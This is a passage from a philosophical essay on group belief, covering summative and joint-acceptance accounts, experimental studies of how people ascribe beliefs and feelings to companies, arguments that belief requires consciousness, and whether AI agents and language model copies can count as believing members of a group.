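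He illustrates this with invented disagreements about whether Facebook believes that remote work is less efficient. Suppose most of the staff and small shareholders think it isn't, most directors and major shareholders think it is, and Mark Zuckerberg, whose opinion outweighs theirs, thinks it isn't. Facebook then has an operative belief that remote work is less efficient, and dominant and authorized beliefs that it isn't. If Zuckerberg changes his mind, the authorized belief changes and the other two stay the same. Two people who know all this might still disagree about what Facebook believes, because one is thinking of the staff and the other of Zuckerberg.

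This means that a group can believe something and also believe its opposite. Broncano-Berrocal says this is harmless because the two beliefs are of different kinds and neither is a belief in a contradiction. But it would be simpler to say that the staff disagree with the chief executive. Broncano-Berrocal replies that dividing a group into subgroups won't explain every internal disagreement. He imagines ten experts and ten non-experts whose opinions carry different weights. Three experts and two non-experts believe p, and the other fifteen people believe p is false, but p wins by 31 points to 30 when the opinions are weighted. Most of the experts and most of the non-experts reject p, so the disagreement isn't between those two subgroups. That is true, but the disagreement needs no further explanation in terms of group beliefs, since five people believe p and fifteen believe it is false.

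The distinction is more useful for assigning blame. If activists say that the police believe people of colour don't belong in certain neighbourhoods, who should be held responsible may depend on whether most officers believe this, or most senior officers, or the chief. But someone could ask who holds the belief without calling all three cases beliefs of the police.

### Eight cases and four families of views

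The examples of the Zuni and the directors who dislike their chief executive have similar structures but produce opposite reactions. The same is true of the examples of the English department and the students measuring a triangle. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that examples alone can't settle what group belief is. He recommends reflective equilibrium, which involves adjusting judgments about cases and general principles until they fit together, and looking for independent support for the result.

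His table, with the expected verdicts added, shows how four families of views score. "Classical" covers the three summative accounts without extra conditions, and joint acceptance stands for all non-summative views.

| Case | Expected verdict | Classical | Common knowledge | Lackey's coherence condition | Joint acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train passengers | belief | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Naked king | no belief | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
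| Philosophy department | belief | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Library Committee | no belief | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| English department | no belief | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Triangle | belief | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Zuni | no belief | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Board and chief executive | belief | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| General criteria for belief | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Classical summativism and joint acceptance each get four of the eight cases right, and the other two views each get three. The last four cases don't affect the ranking, because they form two opposed pairs and every view gets one case in each pair right.

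The other two views score lower only because of the train passengers, and those marks are doubtful. Broncano-Berrocal says that members of large unstructured groups will probably have conflicting grounds for their beliefs. That may be true of a nation, but the passengers have presumably all looked at their tickets or the departure board, so they meet Lackey's condition. They may also have common knowledge, if it is only a disposition, since most of them would say that everyone on board knows where the train is going. Changing these two marks gives all four views four out of eight. This supports Broncano-Berrocal's claim about examples better than his own scoring does.

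Other marks are doubtful too. Weighted summativism can give the expected verdict on the Library Committee. Broncano-Berrocal doesn't count this, because many summativists deny that a committee's remit limits its beliefs. Classical summativism may also be right about the English department, since only half its members believe, in the ordinary sense, that Peters is the best.

The matter therefore has to be decided by the general criteria, which include that beliefs are involuntary, aim at truth and respond to evidence, and that liars believe what they say is false. Broncano-Berrocal says that summative accounts can explain these features more easily, though he warns that this isn't conclusive. The table's single row on these features leaves out a lot of disagreement. Brown's detective example suggests that, on a summative account, a group's belief may fail to respond to evidence that most of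 its members have. The row also counts against non-summative views in general, but the table omits functionalism, which makes responding to evidence part of what belief is.

### What ordinary speakers say

The marks also depend on philosophers' reactions to the cases. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, tested how other people talk about groups. They gave eight short stories to each of 116 Yale students and faculty recruited outside a dining hall. In four of the stories, all the members had an attitude that the group arguably lacked. For example, the members of an organisation that opposes the death penalty also form a historical society, and the question is whether the society wants to fight the death penalty. In the other four, the group arguably had a state that no member had. In one of these, an organisation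 builds a space shuttle, although nobody works on every part of it. In another, a community association whose members are split between punk and classical music settles on classic rock.

Some participants answered questions about the group, some about whether any member had the state, and some about whether each member did, all on a scale from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes"). In stories like the one about the space shuttle, participants gave much higher answers about the group than about its members, and their average answer about the group was significantly above the midpoint. The type of question accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in answers. In stories like the one about the historical society, answers were higher about the members than about the group, and the type of question accounted for 42 per cent of the variation. The second result favours Gilbert's verdict on the Library Committee,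 which also shares all its members with another group.

The study is good evidence that people don't always use statements about groups as shorthand for statements about members, but it is weaker evidence about belief. The space shuttle story is about knowing how to build something, and a team can have abilities that none of its members has. The music story is about preference, and "the association prefers classic rock" may just mean that it chose classic rock. Each participant also answered only one type of question, so nobody had to say both that the association preferred classic rock and that no member did.

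In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains. Regions that are active when people think about others' minds responded about as strongly to groups as to individuals, even when participants were only predicting behaviour and read no words such as "thinks". The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been thinking about the groups' members. The comparison for predictions included only 20 people, so it could easily have missed a small difference. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jenkins adds that the questionnaire alone doesn't show that people ascribed mental states to the groups.

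Later experiments asked about belief directly, but with a less suitable story. Three directors hear that a new programme will raise profits and, depending on the version, either harm or help the environment. In some versions they personally oppose the programme, but the board's rules oblige them to approve it. More than half of 650 American respondents gave the board and the directors the same score for believing that the programme would have this environmental effect, and the board's average score was only slightly higher. This result does little to support summativism, because almost any account would imply that the board and the directors believed the same thing about the environment. The directors objected to the programme, not to the forecast. A story like the one about the department that recommends Jane would be a better test.

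### What makes them all beliefs

Even if people use "believes" in several ways, a monist can ask why all of these uses are about belief. A theory that explained the beliefs of crowds summatively and those of organisations by joint acceptance would fit more cases than either account alone. Broncano-Berrocal, though a pluralist, objects that such a theory may just list two different things. A rejectionist would say that the first is belief and the second is acceptance.

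His own three kinds avoid this objection because each consists of beliefs that members hold. But this also makes his view hard to distinguish from monism. All three kinds fit the formula that a group believes p if enough of its members do, weighted by how much each member counts. For a dominant belief everyone counts equally, for an operative belief only operative members count, and for an authorized belief the group's rules set the weights. A monist could say that "Facebook believes" has one meaning and that context determines whose opinions count, just as it determines who "Russia" refers to.

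A mixed theory might instead use functionalism to explain what the kinds of group belief have in common. An employee's belief about a pump and the mark in the company's database could both be beliefs because of the functions they perform. This explanation doesn't extend easily to summaries of opinion, since most Russians' thinking Rasputin evil seems to have had no effects beyond those of what individual Russians thought. But the functionalist could say that the sentence about Rasputin, like "the jurors believe", ascribes beliefs to many people rather than to one further believer. "Believes" would then mean the same for populations as for organisations. The functionalist would agree with Quinton about populations and disagree with him only about organisations.

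## Whether group belief requires experience

If an employee's opinion about a pump and a mark in the company's database are both beliefs because of what they do, neither has to involve experience. The employee may feel sure that the pump will leak, but the database doesn't feel sure of anything, and most people would say the company doesn't either. Several philosophers think the company can't have beliefs for this reason.

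The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two things that people call consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if it is an experience, meaning that it feels like something to the person who has it, as toothache does. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for controlling action. The two usually occur together, as when a driver has a visual experience of a red light and can also use the information to decide to brake. But someone who says that companies aren't conscious may be denying that they have one kind of consciousness, not both.

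It also matters whether the consciousness in question is the group's or its members'. Each of the ten detectives can use the facts they know, but the team can't use all six together, because nobody has combined them. The pump company uses the information that order 207 will leak when it holds the crates and orders new seals, although no employee has that information. So either a group or its members can have access to information without the other. Experience in a group is harder to find. Everyone in a concert audience may be enjoying the music, but it doesn't follow that the audience itself has an experience of enjoyment in addition to theirs.

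### What each account needs

On a summative account, a group believes p only if some of its members do. The members must therefore be capable of experience if individual belief requires it, but the group needs no experience of its own. The same is true of premise-based aggregation, which requires members to have beliefs about the premises.

Joint acceptance does not require any member to believe p, but it does require members to have other beliefs. On Gilbert's account, members must intentionally express their willingness to commit themselves, and this must be common knowledge among them. Since knowing something normally involves believing it, Joe and Karen must believe a good deal about each other, even if neither believes that it is a lovely day. If belief requires experience, beings without experience could not form a joint commitment. Tuomela's account also requires operative members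 to mutually believe that they have accepted p.

Functionalism and interpretationism require no experience by definition, either in the group or in its members. But neither theory implies that groups lack experience. Someone who is also a functionalist about experience may think that a group with the right organisation would have it.

Most non-summativists deny that groups have experiences. Overgaard and Salice (2019) collect their statements in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*. Pettit thinks some organisations have minds of their own, but he thinks this is consistent with denying any collective consciousness. Tollefsen doubts that a group experiences anything "except through its members", but holds that something can be an intentional agent without phenomenal consciousness. Gilbert and Pilchman concede that groups seem to have no feelings, if feelings essentially involve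 subjective experience, but deny that this settles whether groups have beliefs. List argues tentatively against phenomenal consciousness in groups, though he thinks group agents certainly have awareness, which is roughly access consciousness.

Huebner allows that collective experience is possible, but he thinks the groups most likely to provide evidence of collective mentality are unlikely to have experiences. He still sees no obvious reason to deny that a research organisation as integrated as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a full set of beliefs and desires.

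### Searle and Kriegel on representation

One argument that belief requires experience is that every mental state that is about something requires it. John Searle bases his version on what he calls aspectual shape, the way a mental state presents its object under one aspect and not another. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Searle holds that only consciousness can explain how a mental state comes to have such a shape. He also holds that all consciousness is in individual brains, so groups have no mental states of their own. He accepts that people think in terms of "we", but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he places the intention "we intend to do this" in each person's brain, and a person could have it even if the other people were a hallucination.

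Uriah Kriegel argues that a genuine representation always represents something *for* someone, and that this involves consciousness. For example, a street map in an empty room might represent the town only for whoever comes in and reads it. His argument is not specifically about groups.

Something like aspectual shape does occur in organisations. A bank may list a customer as a bad risk under her maiden name and send her a loan offer under her married name. To predict how the bank will treat her next application, one has to know which name is on it. Searle would presumably say that the names mean something only because conscious people use them. He may be right, but this reply depends on a general theory of how anything comes to represent anything. Overgaard and Salice don't need such a theory because they argue only about belief.

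### The Argument from Endorsement

Their target is the view that groups literally have beliefs of their own but no experiences. Put in steps, their argument is this:

1. A subject believes p only if it takes p to be true, or *endorses* p.
2. A subject endorses p only if it is disposed, in the right circumstances, to judge consciously that p.
3. A group without consciousness is not disposed to judge anything consciously.
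4. So a group without consciousness does not believe anything.

Overgaard and Salice regard the first premise as almost trivial, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried. In their sense, endorsing something doesn't mean approving of it on reflection. For example, a visitor on a glass platform over a canyon may be convinced that it is safe and still, in some part of her mind, take it to be dangerous. Endorsement also comes in degrees. Someone may be certain that Paris is the largest city in France but less sure that Marseille is the second largest.

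The second premise, that believing p requires a disposition to judge consciously that p, is the controversial one. To judge consciously that p is to think it and assent to it, so that p seems true. The premise requires only that the disposition would normally show itself when the person is awake, considering the question, and neither confused nor deceiving herself. Believers don't have to be having such thoughts all the time, because most beliefs are dormant most of the time. They don't have to be able to report their beliefs either, so a completely paralysed patient can have them. Nor does every judgment reveal a belief. A traveller may judge that her flight leaves at noon and then realise she knew all along that it was 12.45.

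Overgaard and Salice defend this premise partly by rejecting other explanations of endorsement. They argue that a state can represent the world as being a certain way, and be mistaken if the world is different, without endorsing anything. Beliefs fit this description, but so do assumptions made for the sake of argument and some visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the viewer's visual system represents two equal lines as unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but a viewer who knows the trick doesn't take them to be unequal.

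A readiness to draw inferences cannot explain endorsement either, since someone who is only working out what would follow from p draws the same inferences as someone who believes it. The remaining suggestion is that behaviour explains endorsement. Overgaard and Salice respond with an example from the philosopher William Alston. A military commander has to move his troops without reliable information about the enemy. He assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense if it has. He may behave, and be disposed to behave, just like a commander who believes that the enemy is on the hill, but he has no settled view about where the enemy is. Conversely, a person determined to hide a belief may be disposed to act as if it were false.

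One could still say that endorsement is a basic attitude that nobody can explain. Overgaard and Salice would accept this only as a last resort, because a disposition to judge consciously seems to explain endorsement well.

Overgaard and Salice also argue that it is close to incoherent to say that someone endorses p but isn't disposed to judge that p. Even when this person is awake, her memory is working, and she considers the question as carefully as possible, p never seems true to her. They think that she plainly doesn't take p to be true. They compare her to a person who supposedly likes the taste of chilli because it activates a pleasure centre in his brain, although he isn't disposed to enjoy it.

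Grammar provides a more realistic case. English speakers can tell at once that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical and that "My phone is cheaper than the one have you" is not. Perhaps some state in their heads represents the rule about when a verb may come before its subject. The philosopher Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. If you ask an ordinary speaker whether she believes the rule, she won't know what to say. She might work it out from examples, but then she would be forming a new belief. When a grammarian considers the rule, it seems true to him. Both of them have the information, but only the grammarian believes it.

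Repressed beliefs, if they exist, look like counterexamples, because the people who have them can't bring them to mind. Overgaard and Salice suggest that repression may hide the disposition to bring the belief to mind without removing it, as packing inside a glass can stop it from shattering while leaving it fragile. Or repression may remove the disposition whenever the person approaches the subject, in which case they say that the belief also disappears for that moment. This is odd, because a repressed belief is supposed to affect the person at just such moments, for instance by making them change the subject.

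### Whether a stable role could explain endorsement

Overgaard and Salice reject the alternative explanations one at a time. A functionalist can agree that none is enough alone, because each covers only part of the functional role of belief. The full role includes being produced by evidence and guiding the believer fairly consistently across situations.

The commander's assumption doesn't have this role. He adopted it because he had to act, not because evidence pointed to the hill. If a scout offers to go and look, the commander will probably send him, which he would have no reason to do if he were sure. He will keep some troops back in case he is wrong. If headquarters asks where the enemy is, he will say he doesn't know.

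One could stipulate that he does not differ from a believer in any of these ways. He then turns the scout away, keeps nothing in reserve, and tells headquarters that the enemy is on the hill, with no wish to mislead anyone. But then it is hard to see why we should say he has no settled view. The same answer works for inference. A mathematician who assumes for the sake of a proof that there is a largest prime number draws conclusions from it, but stops relying on them when the proof is finished. People who hide their beliefs still use them to decide what to hide.

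Organisations can show the same difference. An airline might assume in its budget that fuel will stay at today's price, while insuring itself against a rise and telling its bank that it can't predict the price. If it bought no insurance, fixed its fares for years ahead and told the bank that the price would hold, a functionalist would have reason to say that it believed this. The pump company's mark does fairly well on this test, since it affects purchasing, accounts and the letter to the customer. But the test excludes some supposed group beliefs, such as a forecast that one department uses and the rest of the company ignores, which is more like the commander's assumption.

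The grammar rule is a harder case for the functionalist, because it guides a speaker in every conversation for decades. But its uses are narrow, since the speaker can't use it to answer an exam question, correct a textbook or win a bet. Stich thought that beliefs are connected by many possible inferences, while subdoxastic states are largely isolated. Overgaard and Salice doubt that this is an independent reason for denying that the speaker believes the rule. They see no reason why unconscious states couldn't have many inferential connections, and they think the missing connection is to conscious thought. But a functionalist can describe what is missing without mentioning consciousness, because the rule doesn't affect what the speaker writes in the exam, whatever she experiences while taking it.

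We could separate these explanations only with a being that could use the rule in all these ways but never experienced anything. It would state the rule, teach it, and withdraw it when someone gave a counterexample. Overgaard and Salice must say that this being doesn't believe the rule. That may be true, but the example of the ordinary speaker gives it little support, because she lacks both the wider uses of the rule and the experience.

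The example of a person to whom p never seems true doesn't settle whether belief requires experience either. In a conscious person, a state with the full role of a belief would normally lead to a conscious judgment, so if she never makes that judgment, we have good evidence that she lacks the state. A functionalist can accept this and say that beliefs cause conscious judgments in conscious creatures, but that these judgments aren't part of what belief is. The comparison with chilli doesn't help, because enjoying a taste is obviously an experience, while the dispute is about whether believing has any such connection with experience.

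### The dilemma for Gilbert

Gilbert and Pilchman can object to an earlier step in the argument. They distinguish collective belief from individual belief and see no reason why concepts designed for individuals should apply neatly to groups. If they are right, a condition on individual belief might not apply to all belief.

Overgaard and Salice reply with a principle that defenders of group minds often use. If certain features are enough for a mental state in a person, they should be enough in a group too, unless there is a relevant difference. By the same principle, features that are enough in a group should be enough in a person. Suppose that a group's state counts as a belief because it represents something, has effects like those of a belief, and has some inferential connections. A speaker's grammar rule may have all these features. If the defender says that the speaker therefore believes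 the rule, she contradicts the Argument from Endorsement. If she says that these features are enough only in groups, she needs to explain why, and saying that people aren't groups is no better an explanation than saying that groups aren't people. The commander example raises a similar problem for the view that a group endorses p when it is disposed to issue statements and take legal action as if p were true.

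The dilemma works against someone who sets easy conditions for group belief, but Gilbert's conditions are specific. She requires a joint commitment, and a rule in one speaker's head is not a joint commitment, so she can accept the principle and still deny that the rule is a belief. A functionalist who requires the wide and stable role can deny it too. Gilbert still has to explain why joint commitments and individual beliefs both count as belief, which rejectionists were already asking her to do.

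A defender of group belief might also say that the members supply the conscious judgments. Overgaard and Salice answer by imagining a man partly made up of tiny people, some of whom are disposed to judge that a grammar rule in his head is true. The man still doesn't believe the rule, because the owner of a belief must be the one disposed to make the judgment, and he has no such disposition.

But the tiny people have no authority to judge on the man's behalf, whereas directors can judge on behalf of their company. If the directors study a report together and all conclude that a pump is unsafe, one could say that the company has made a conscious judgment through them. Tollefsen's remark that groups experience things only through their members suggests something similar. However, this is little help to a non-summativist, because no member makes the judgment in the case of the department that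 recommends Jane or in the case of order 207.

Summativists may need the idea more. On Quinton's view, a statement about what the working class believes ascribes beliefs to workers, who each own their beliefs and can judge consciously for themselves. Overgaard and Salice do not dispute this. But a summativist who treats a company as itself a believer, perhaps to blame it, ascribes a belief to something that can judge only through its members.

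### Whether access can exist without experience

Defenders of group belief can also object that the argument concerns the wrong kind of consciousness, since believers may need only access consciousness. List thinks groups have it, Tollefsen seems to agree, and Huebner regards it as an open empirical question whether any group has the mechanisms for it. Overgaard and Salice reply that this defence works only if access consciousness is possible without any experience and the conscious judgment in the second premise involves only access consciousness.

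They doubt the first claim for several reasons. Access and experience may be the same thing under two descriptions, as water is H₂O. Or access may depend on experience, as the fragility of a glass depends on its structure. Block thinks some states have access without experience, and cites a patient who considered himself blind but could read words in a limited part of his visual field. The patient had no experience of seeing the words and "just knew" what they were. But he presumably had many other experiences, and Block denies that a creature with none could have access consciousness.

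Overgaard and Salice admit that some of this rests on intuition about what we are willing to call conscious. A functionalist could give up the word and still hold that the pump company can use information in working out what to do. The suggestion that access and experience are identical could even help defenders of group belief. If it is true, a company with access consciousness also has experience, so the third premise doesn't apply to it.

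Their case against the second claim uses the example of Jack, who believes that penguins live at the South Pole but isn't thinking about penguins while he looks in the fridge for beer. His belief may still be access conscious, if its content is ready for use in his reasoning. Adding another available state with the same content, or one that represents his belief, wouldn't bring the belief consciously to mind, because these states are also only ready for use. Overgaard and Salice conclude that experience is missing, though they concede that they haven't excluded every other explanation.

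Another explanation is that the content is actually used. If a child asks Jack where penguins live and he answers, he uses the information rather than just having it ready. Likewise, the pump company uses its information when it orders different seals. Overgaard and Salice could object that using information isn't the same as consciously judging it to be true, since a sleepwalker may use information about where the door is. This objection is fair if belief requires a disposition to have experiences of judging. But a functionalist denies that requirement, so the example of Jack can't establish it.

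Overgaard and Salice don't claim to have refuted every version of the idea that groups have minds. Its defenders could instead attribute desires and intentions to groups, or states that merely resemble beliefs, like the belief-proxies that Hiller and Randall would settle for. They could also say that groups do have experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Overgaard and Salice suggest that defenders of group minds might do better to accept group consciousness than to do without it.

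### Sosa's denial that groups believe

Sosa (2023), in *Belief beyond groups*, reaches the stronger conclusion that groups cannot believe anything. Sosa holds that consciousness integrates a person's beliefs into a framework of rational relations, and that this gives belief its distinctive character. When people criticise a company as they might criticise an irrational person, they may have noticed a real failure, but it is a different kind of failure from irrational belief. Sosa thinks this view can, in a way, accommodate the cases Lackey discusses.

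The detective example shows why this might be attractive. If one person had all six facts about Bill in mind at once, she would probably notice that he couldn't have reached the station. The team has no single mind that could combine the facts. But information can also be combined without consciousness. The answer to a problem sometimes occurs to people while they are thinking about something else, and the pump company's software combined three entries that no employee had compared. If integration matters, a functionalist can require it without also requiring consciousness.

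If Sosa is right that companies believe nothing, Philip Morris did not lie in Lackey's sense, although the people who ran it may have lied. We could still hold the company responsible for deceiving the public, but we would have to explain its responsibility without appealing to what it believed.

### Experiments on companies' feelings

In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published experiments on whether people think of companies as having experiences. Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that participants rated sentences about the imaginary Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences about what Acme believed, wanted, intended, knew or had decided averaged between 5.2 and 6.6. Sentences about experiences, such as great joy, excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square, averaged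 between 2.1 and 4.7. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people ascribe mental states to companies, but not states that require phenomenal consciousness.

If that is correct, most people don't think a group needs experience to believe something. Sytsma and Machery found the same pattern when they gave the ten sentences to 51 people. "Acme Corporation believes that its profit margin will soon increase" scored 5.8, while "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" scored 1.6. But they thought the explanation might lie in behaviour. They asked 22 other people about sentences describing actions, and "building a new factory" scored 6.7, while "eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. People may find it odd to say that a company is joyful or in pain because a company can't smile, laugh or cry out, without thinking about experience at all.

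Knobe and Prinz had also compared sentences with and without the word "feeling", which should avoid this problem because all of them are about the same company. Sytsma and Machery noticed that only the sentences without "feeling" specified what the company was upset about or regretted, so they tried it the other way round. They also tested a pair about depression:

| Experiment | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
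|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Prinz | "regrets its recent decision": 6.1 | "is feeling regret": 2.8 |
| Knobe and Prinz | "is upset about the court's recent ruling": 5.3 | "is feeling upset": 1.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery | "regrets": 3.2 | "is feeling regret about its recent decision": 3.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery | "is upset": 3.0 | "is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling": 3.9 |
| Sytsma and Machery | "is depressed": 4.1 | "is feeling depressed": 4.0 |

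The large differences that Knobe and Prinz found disappeared. The small differences in the opposite direction were not statistically significant at the usual level. The low score for "Acme Corporation regrets" isn't surprising, since it is hardly a sentence. In the depression experiment, 48 people read about a stockbroker who described depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes. Acme was in this state because its departments had paused their projects when cash ran low. Even with this functional description, the average answers were close to the middle of the scale.

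Adam Arico later varied the two factors separately, using sentences about McDonald's and about a man called Donald. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reports that the word "feeling" did not affect how natural the sentences sounded, but that adding a phrase such as "about the court's ruling" affected it substantially. Participants found it stranger to say that McDonald's was upset than that Donald was, mainly when the sentence gave no reason.

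Some people are also more willing than others to ascribe experience to groups. Reuter mentions that Huebner and colleagues replicated Knobe and Prinz's results in 2010 but found significant differences between cultures. In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* (2019), Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 117 students in the Tokyo area about a food company. Some read that its departments cooperated and its staff met often, while others read that the departments worked separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave the close-knit company an average of 3.18 for capacities such as joy, fear and pain, and the other company 2.65. For capacities such as planning and making decisions, the averages were 3.85 and 2.62. Students who read about the close-knit company leaned slightly towards agreeing that it could have feelings, although they gave its individual members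 a higher score, 3.59.

However, these ratings may not always be about the company. *Thinking things and feeling things* (Phelan, Arico and Nichols, 2013) examined the evidence that people ascribe thoughts but not feelings to things without the right kind of body. According to Reuter, when people in the study were asked to replace a group's name with a pronoun, they were more likely to choose a plural one in sentences about mental states, whether or not the states involved experience. This suggests that they were thinking of the members. The same may be true when people agree that a fraternity got drunk because its members did, an example that Jenkins and colleagues mention. In the blog post *The analytic functionalists were probably right*, Phelan argues that sentences about groups support the idea that feelings require a body only if people ascribe the states to groups over and above their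 members. Pronouns are weak evidence of this, since English speakers often call a single company "they". In the space shuttle story that Jenkins and colleagues used, people clearly distinguished the organisation from its members.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would leave the philosophical question open, because a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. "The car doesn't want to start" sounds fine to people who know that cars don't want anything. Overgaard and Salice can say that people who speak of Acme's beliefs are talking the same way. But their argument relies partly on the claim that it seems incoherent for someone to take p to be true without being disposed to judge it consciously. Researchers could test whether other people share that reaction by describing an organisation that has no experiences and asking whether it could take something to be true, but none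 of these experiments included that question.

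## Whether AI agents can be the members these accounts need

Several accounts of group belief depend on whether the group's members have beliefs themselves. A company's human staff clearly do, but if the company gives some of its work to AI agents, it is less clear that those agents have beliefs.

A language model takes a stretch of text, called its context, and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking a likely one, adding it to the context and repeating the calculation. The calculation uses billions of numbers called weights, which stay fixed after training, so a company can run many copies of one model at once. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes how developers turn a model into an agent. They write a prompt that describes the agent and its objectives, add other information, and ask for an action. Other software then carries out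 what the model writes, for instance by running it as code.

Suppose the pump company sets up ten agents to decide whether a new lot of seals is safe. One reads laboratory reports, another reads customers' complaints, and so on. Each has its own context, so it has access to what another agent has read only if that agent sends it a message or writes to a shared file. A coordinator, which can be another agent or an ordinary program, divides up the work and assembles the answer.

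Engineers already talk about the beliefs of such agents. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, describe agents that find and move objects in simulated rooms. The agents first agree on a set of rules, and each then keeps a record of where things are and what its partner believes. If Bob sends the message "I found an apple in the bedroom", Alice records that Bob believes the apple is in the bedroom. The agents send messages mainly when their records suggest a conflict, such as both planning to search the same room. This reduced communication by 64 to 79 per cent compared with the best earlier system. Although the records are useful, a philosopher may still question whether Alice has any beliefs.

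### Ten agents or three models

Suppose eight of the company's ten agents run on one model, and the other two run on two different models. The eight conclude that the seals are safe, and the other two conclude that they aren't. If each running copy, or instance, is a member, eight of the ten members believe the seals are safe. If each model is a member, two of the three members believe they aren't. So on simple summativism, what the system believes depends on whether we count instances or models as its members.

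Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review several ways to count minds in these systems. Counting machines doesn't work well, because one conversation may pass through computers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip may handle many conversations at once. A drawback of counting models is that one model behaves very differently in different contexts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, links the entity we talk to with the memory of a particular conversation. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously both the view that a mind is the model as it runs in one conversation and the view that it is a character, or persona, that a model adopts across many conversations. On the persona view, eight copies that all act as the usual helpful assistant would be one mind, so the count would again be one out of three.

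The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a single conversation doesn't contain a lasting mind, because only the transcript and the model's weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results from earlier steps and uses them later. They tested this with a conversation in which a model had come to describe itself as conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it answered each time that it was a "ghost in the machine". When they altered the stored results for its earlier turns but left the transcript unchanged, it answered all ten times that it was a language model. The stored results clearly affect how the model describes itself, but in ordinary use the model computes them from the transcript, so Birch could regard them as the transcript in another form.

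The right way to count AI agents may depend on why we are counting them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. They want the law to deter harmful agents, so they count by goals. They compare the copies to twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to treat them as one. This test is sensible for deterrence but less suitable for belief. We would count directors who share every goal as separate directors, and they can still disagree about whether a seal is safe.

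For belief, whether copies can disagree seems more relevant. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had a model reason about the same case five separate times, then asked it repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Across two models and three kinds of task, typically about half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. So copies with the same starting information can disagree, and agents that have read different documents will presumably differ more. If the model were the member, it would often believe and disbelieve the same thing, which is a good reason to count instances, rather than the model, as members.

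However, copies often agree almost perfectly. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted five times on behalf of each human voter. Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99 per cent of voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. For nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.391, that is 9/4.128, or about 2.2. If the errors of the pump company's eight copies had a correlation of 0.9, they would be equivalent to 8/7.3, or about 1.1 votes, and the two other agents could outweigh them.

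But this formula measures how far agreement is evidence of the truth, not how many believers there are. If eight directors get all their opinions from the same newspaper, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, but there are still eight of them. Weighted summativism can discount the copies if the system's own rules do, for example by giving each model one vote. Without such a rule, a developer can create a majority by starting more copies. This problem is less serious for human groups, because a company that wants to pack its board has to find willing people.

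Asking the copies whether they are one or many won't settle the question either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that variants of a model protected whichever attribute they identified with. A variant that identifies with its weights might regard an identical copy as itself, while one that identifies with its conversation might not.

### Whether language models have beliefs

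Even minimal summativism, which Faria defends, requires at least one member to believe p. A common objection to counting AI agents as believers is that a language model only predicts the next word. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people came to track the truth about many things because this helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track which sentences are true because this helps it predict text.

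To find out whether it does, researchers train a second, smaller program called a probe to read the model's internal activity and classify sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for what a probe finds. An internal state is more like a belief the better it meets them:

1. Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
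2. Coherence: it is consistent, including when someone rephrases a sentence or joins it to others.
3. Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model uses it in deciding what to write.

One early probe seemed to meet the first standard, with an accuracy of over 80 per cent on common facts. But its test sentences, such as "Penguins can fly", included no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some further training. The probe had apparently found something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. Only one method of measurement failed here, and the model may have had beliefs that the probe missed.

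Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets a more ambitious goal, thought logging. A thought log would record all of an AI system's relevant beliefs, desires and similar attitudes over time. With such a log, the pump company could check whether its eight agents believed the seals were safe or had only written that they were.

An interpretationist can start from behaviour instead. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that we should ascribe beliefs and desires to instances of a model because doing so lets us predict what the instances do. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, Goldstein and Lederman expect an instance to try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue any goals in its prompt.

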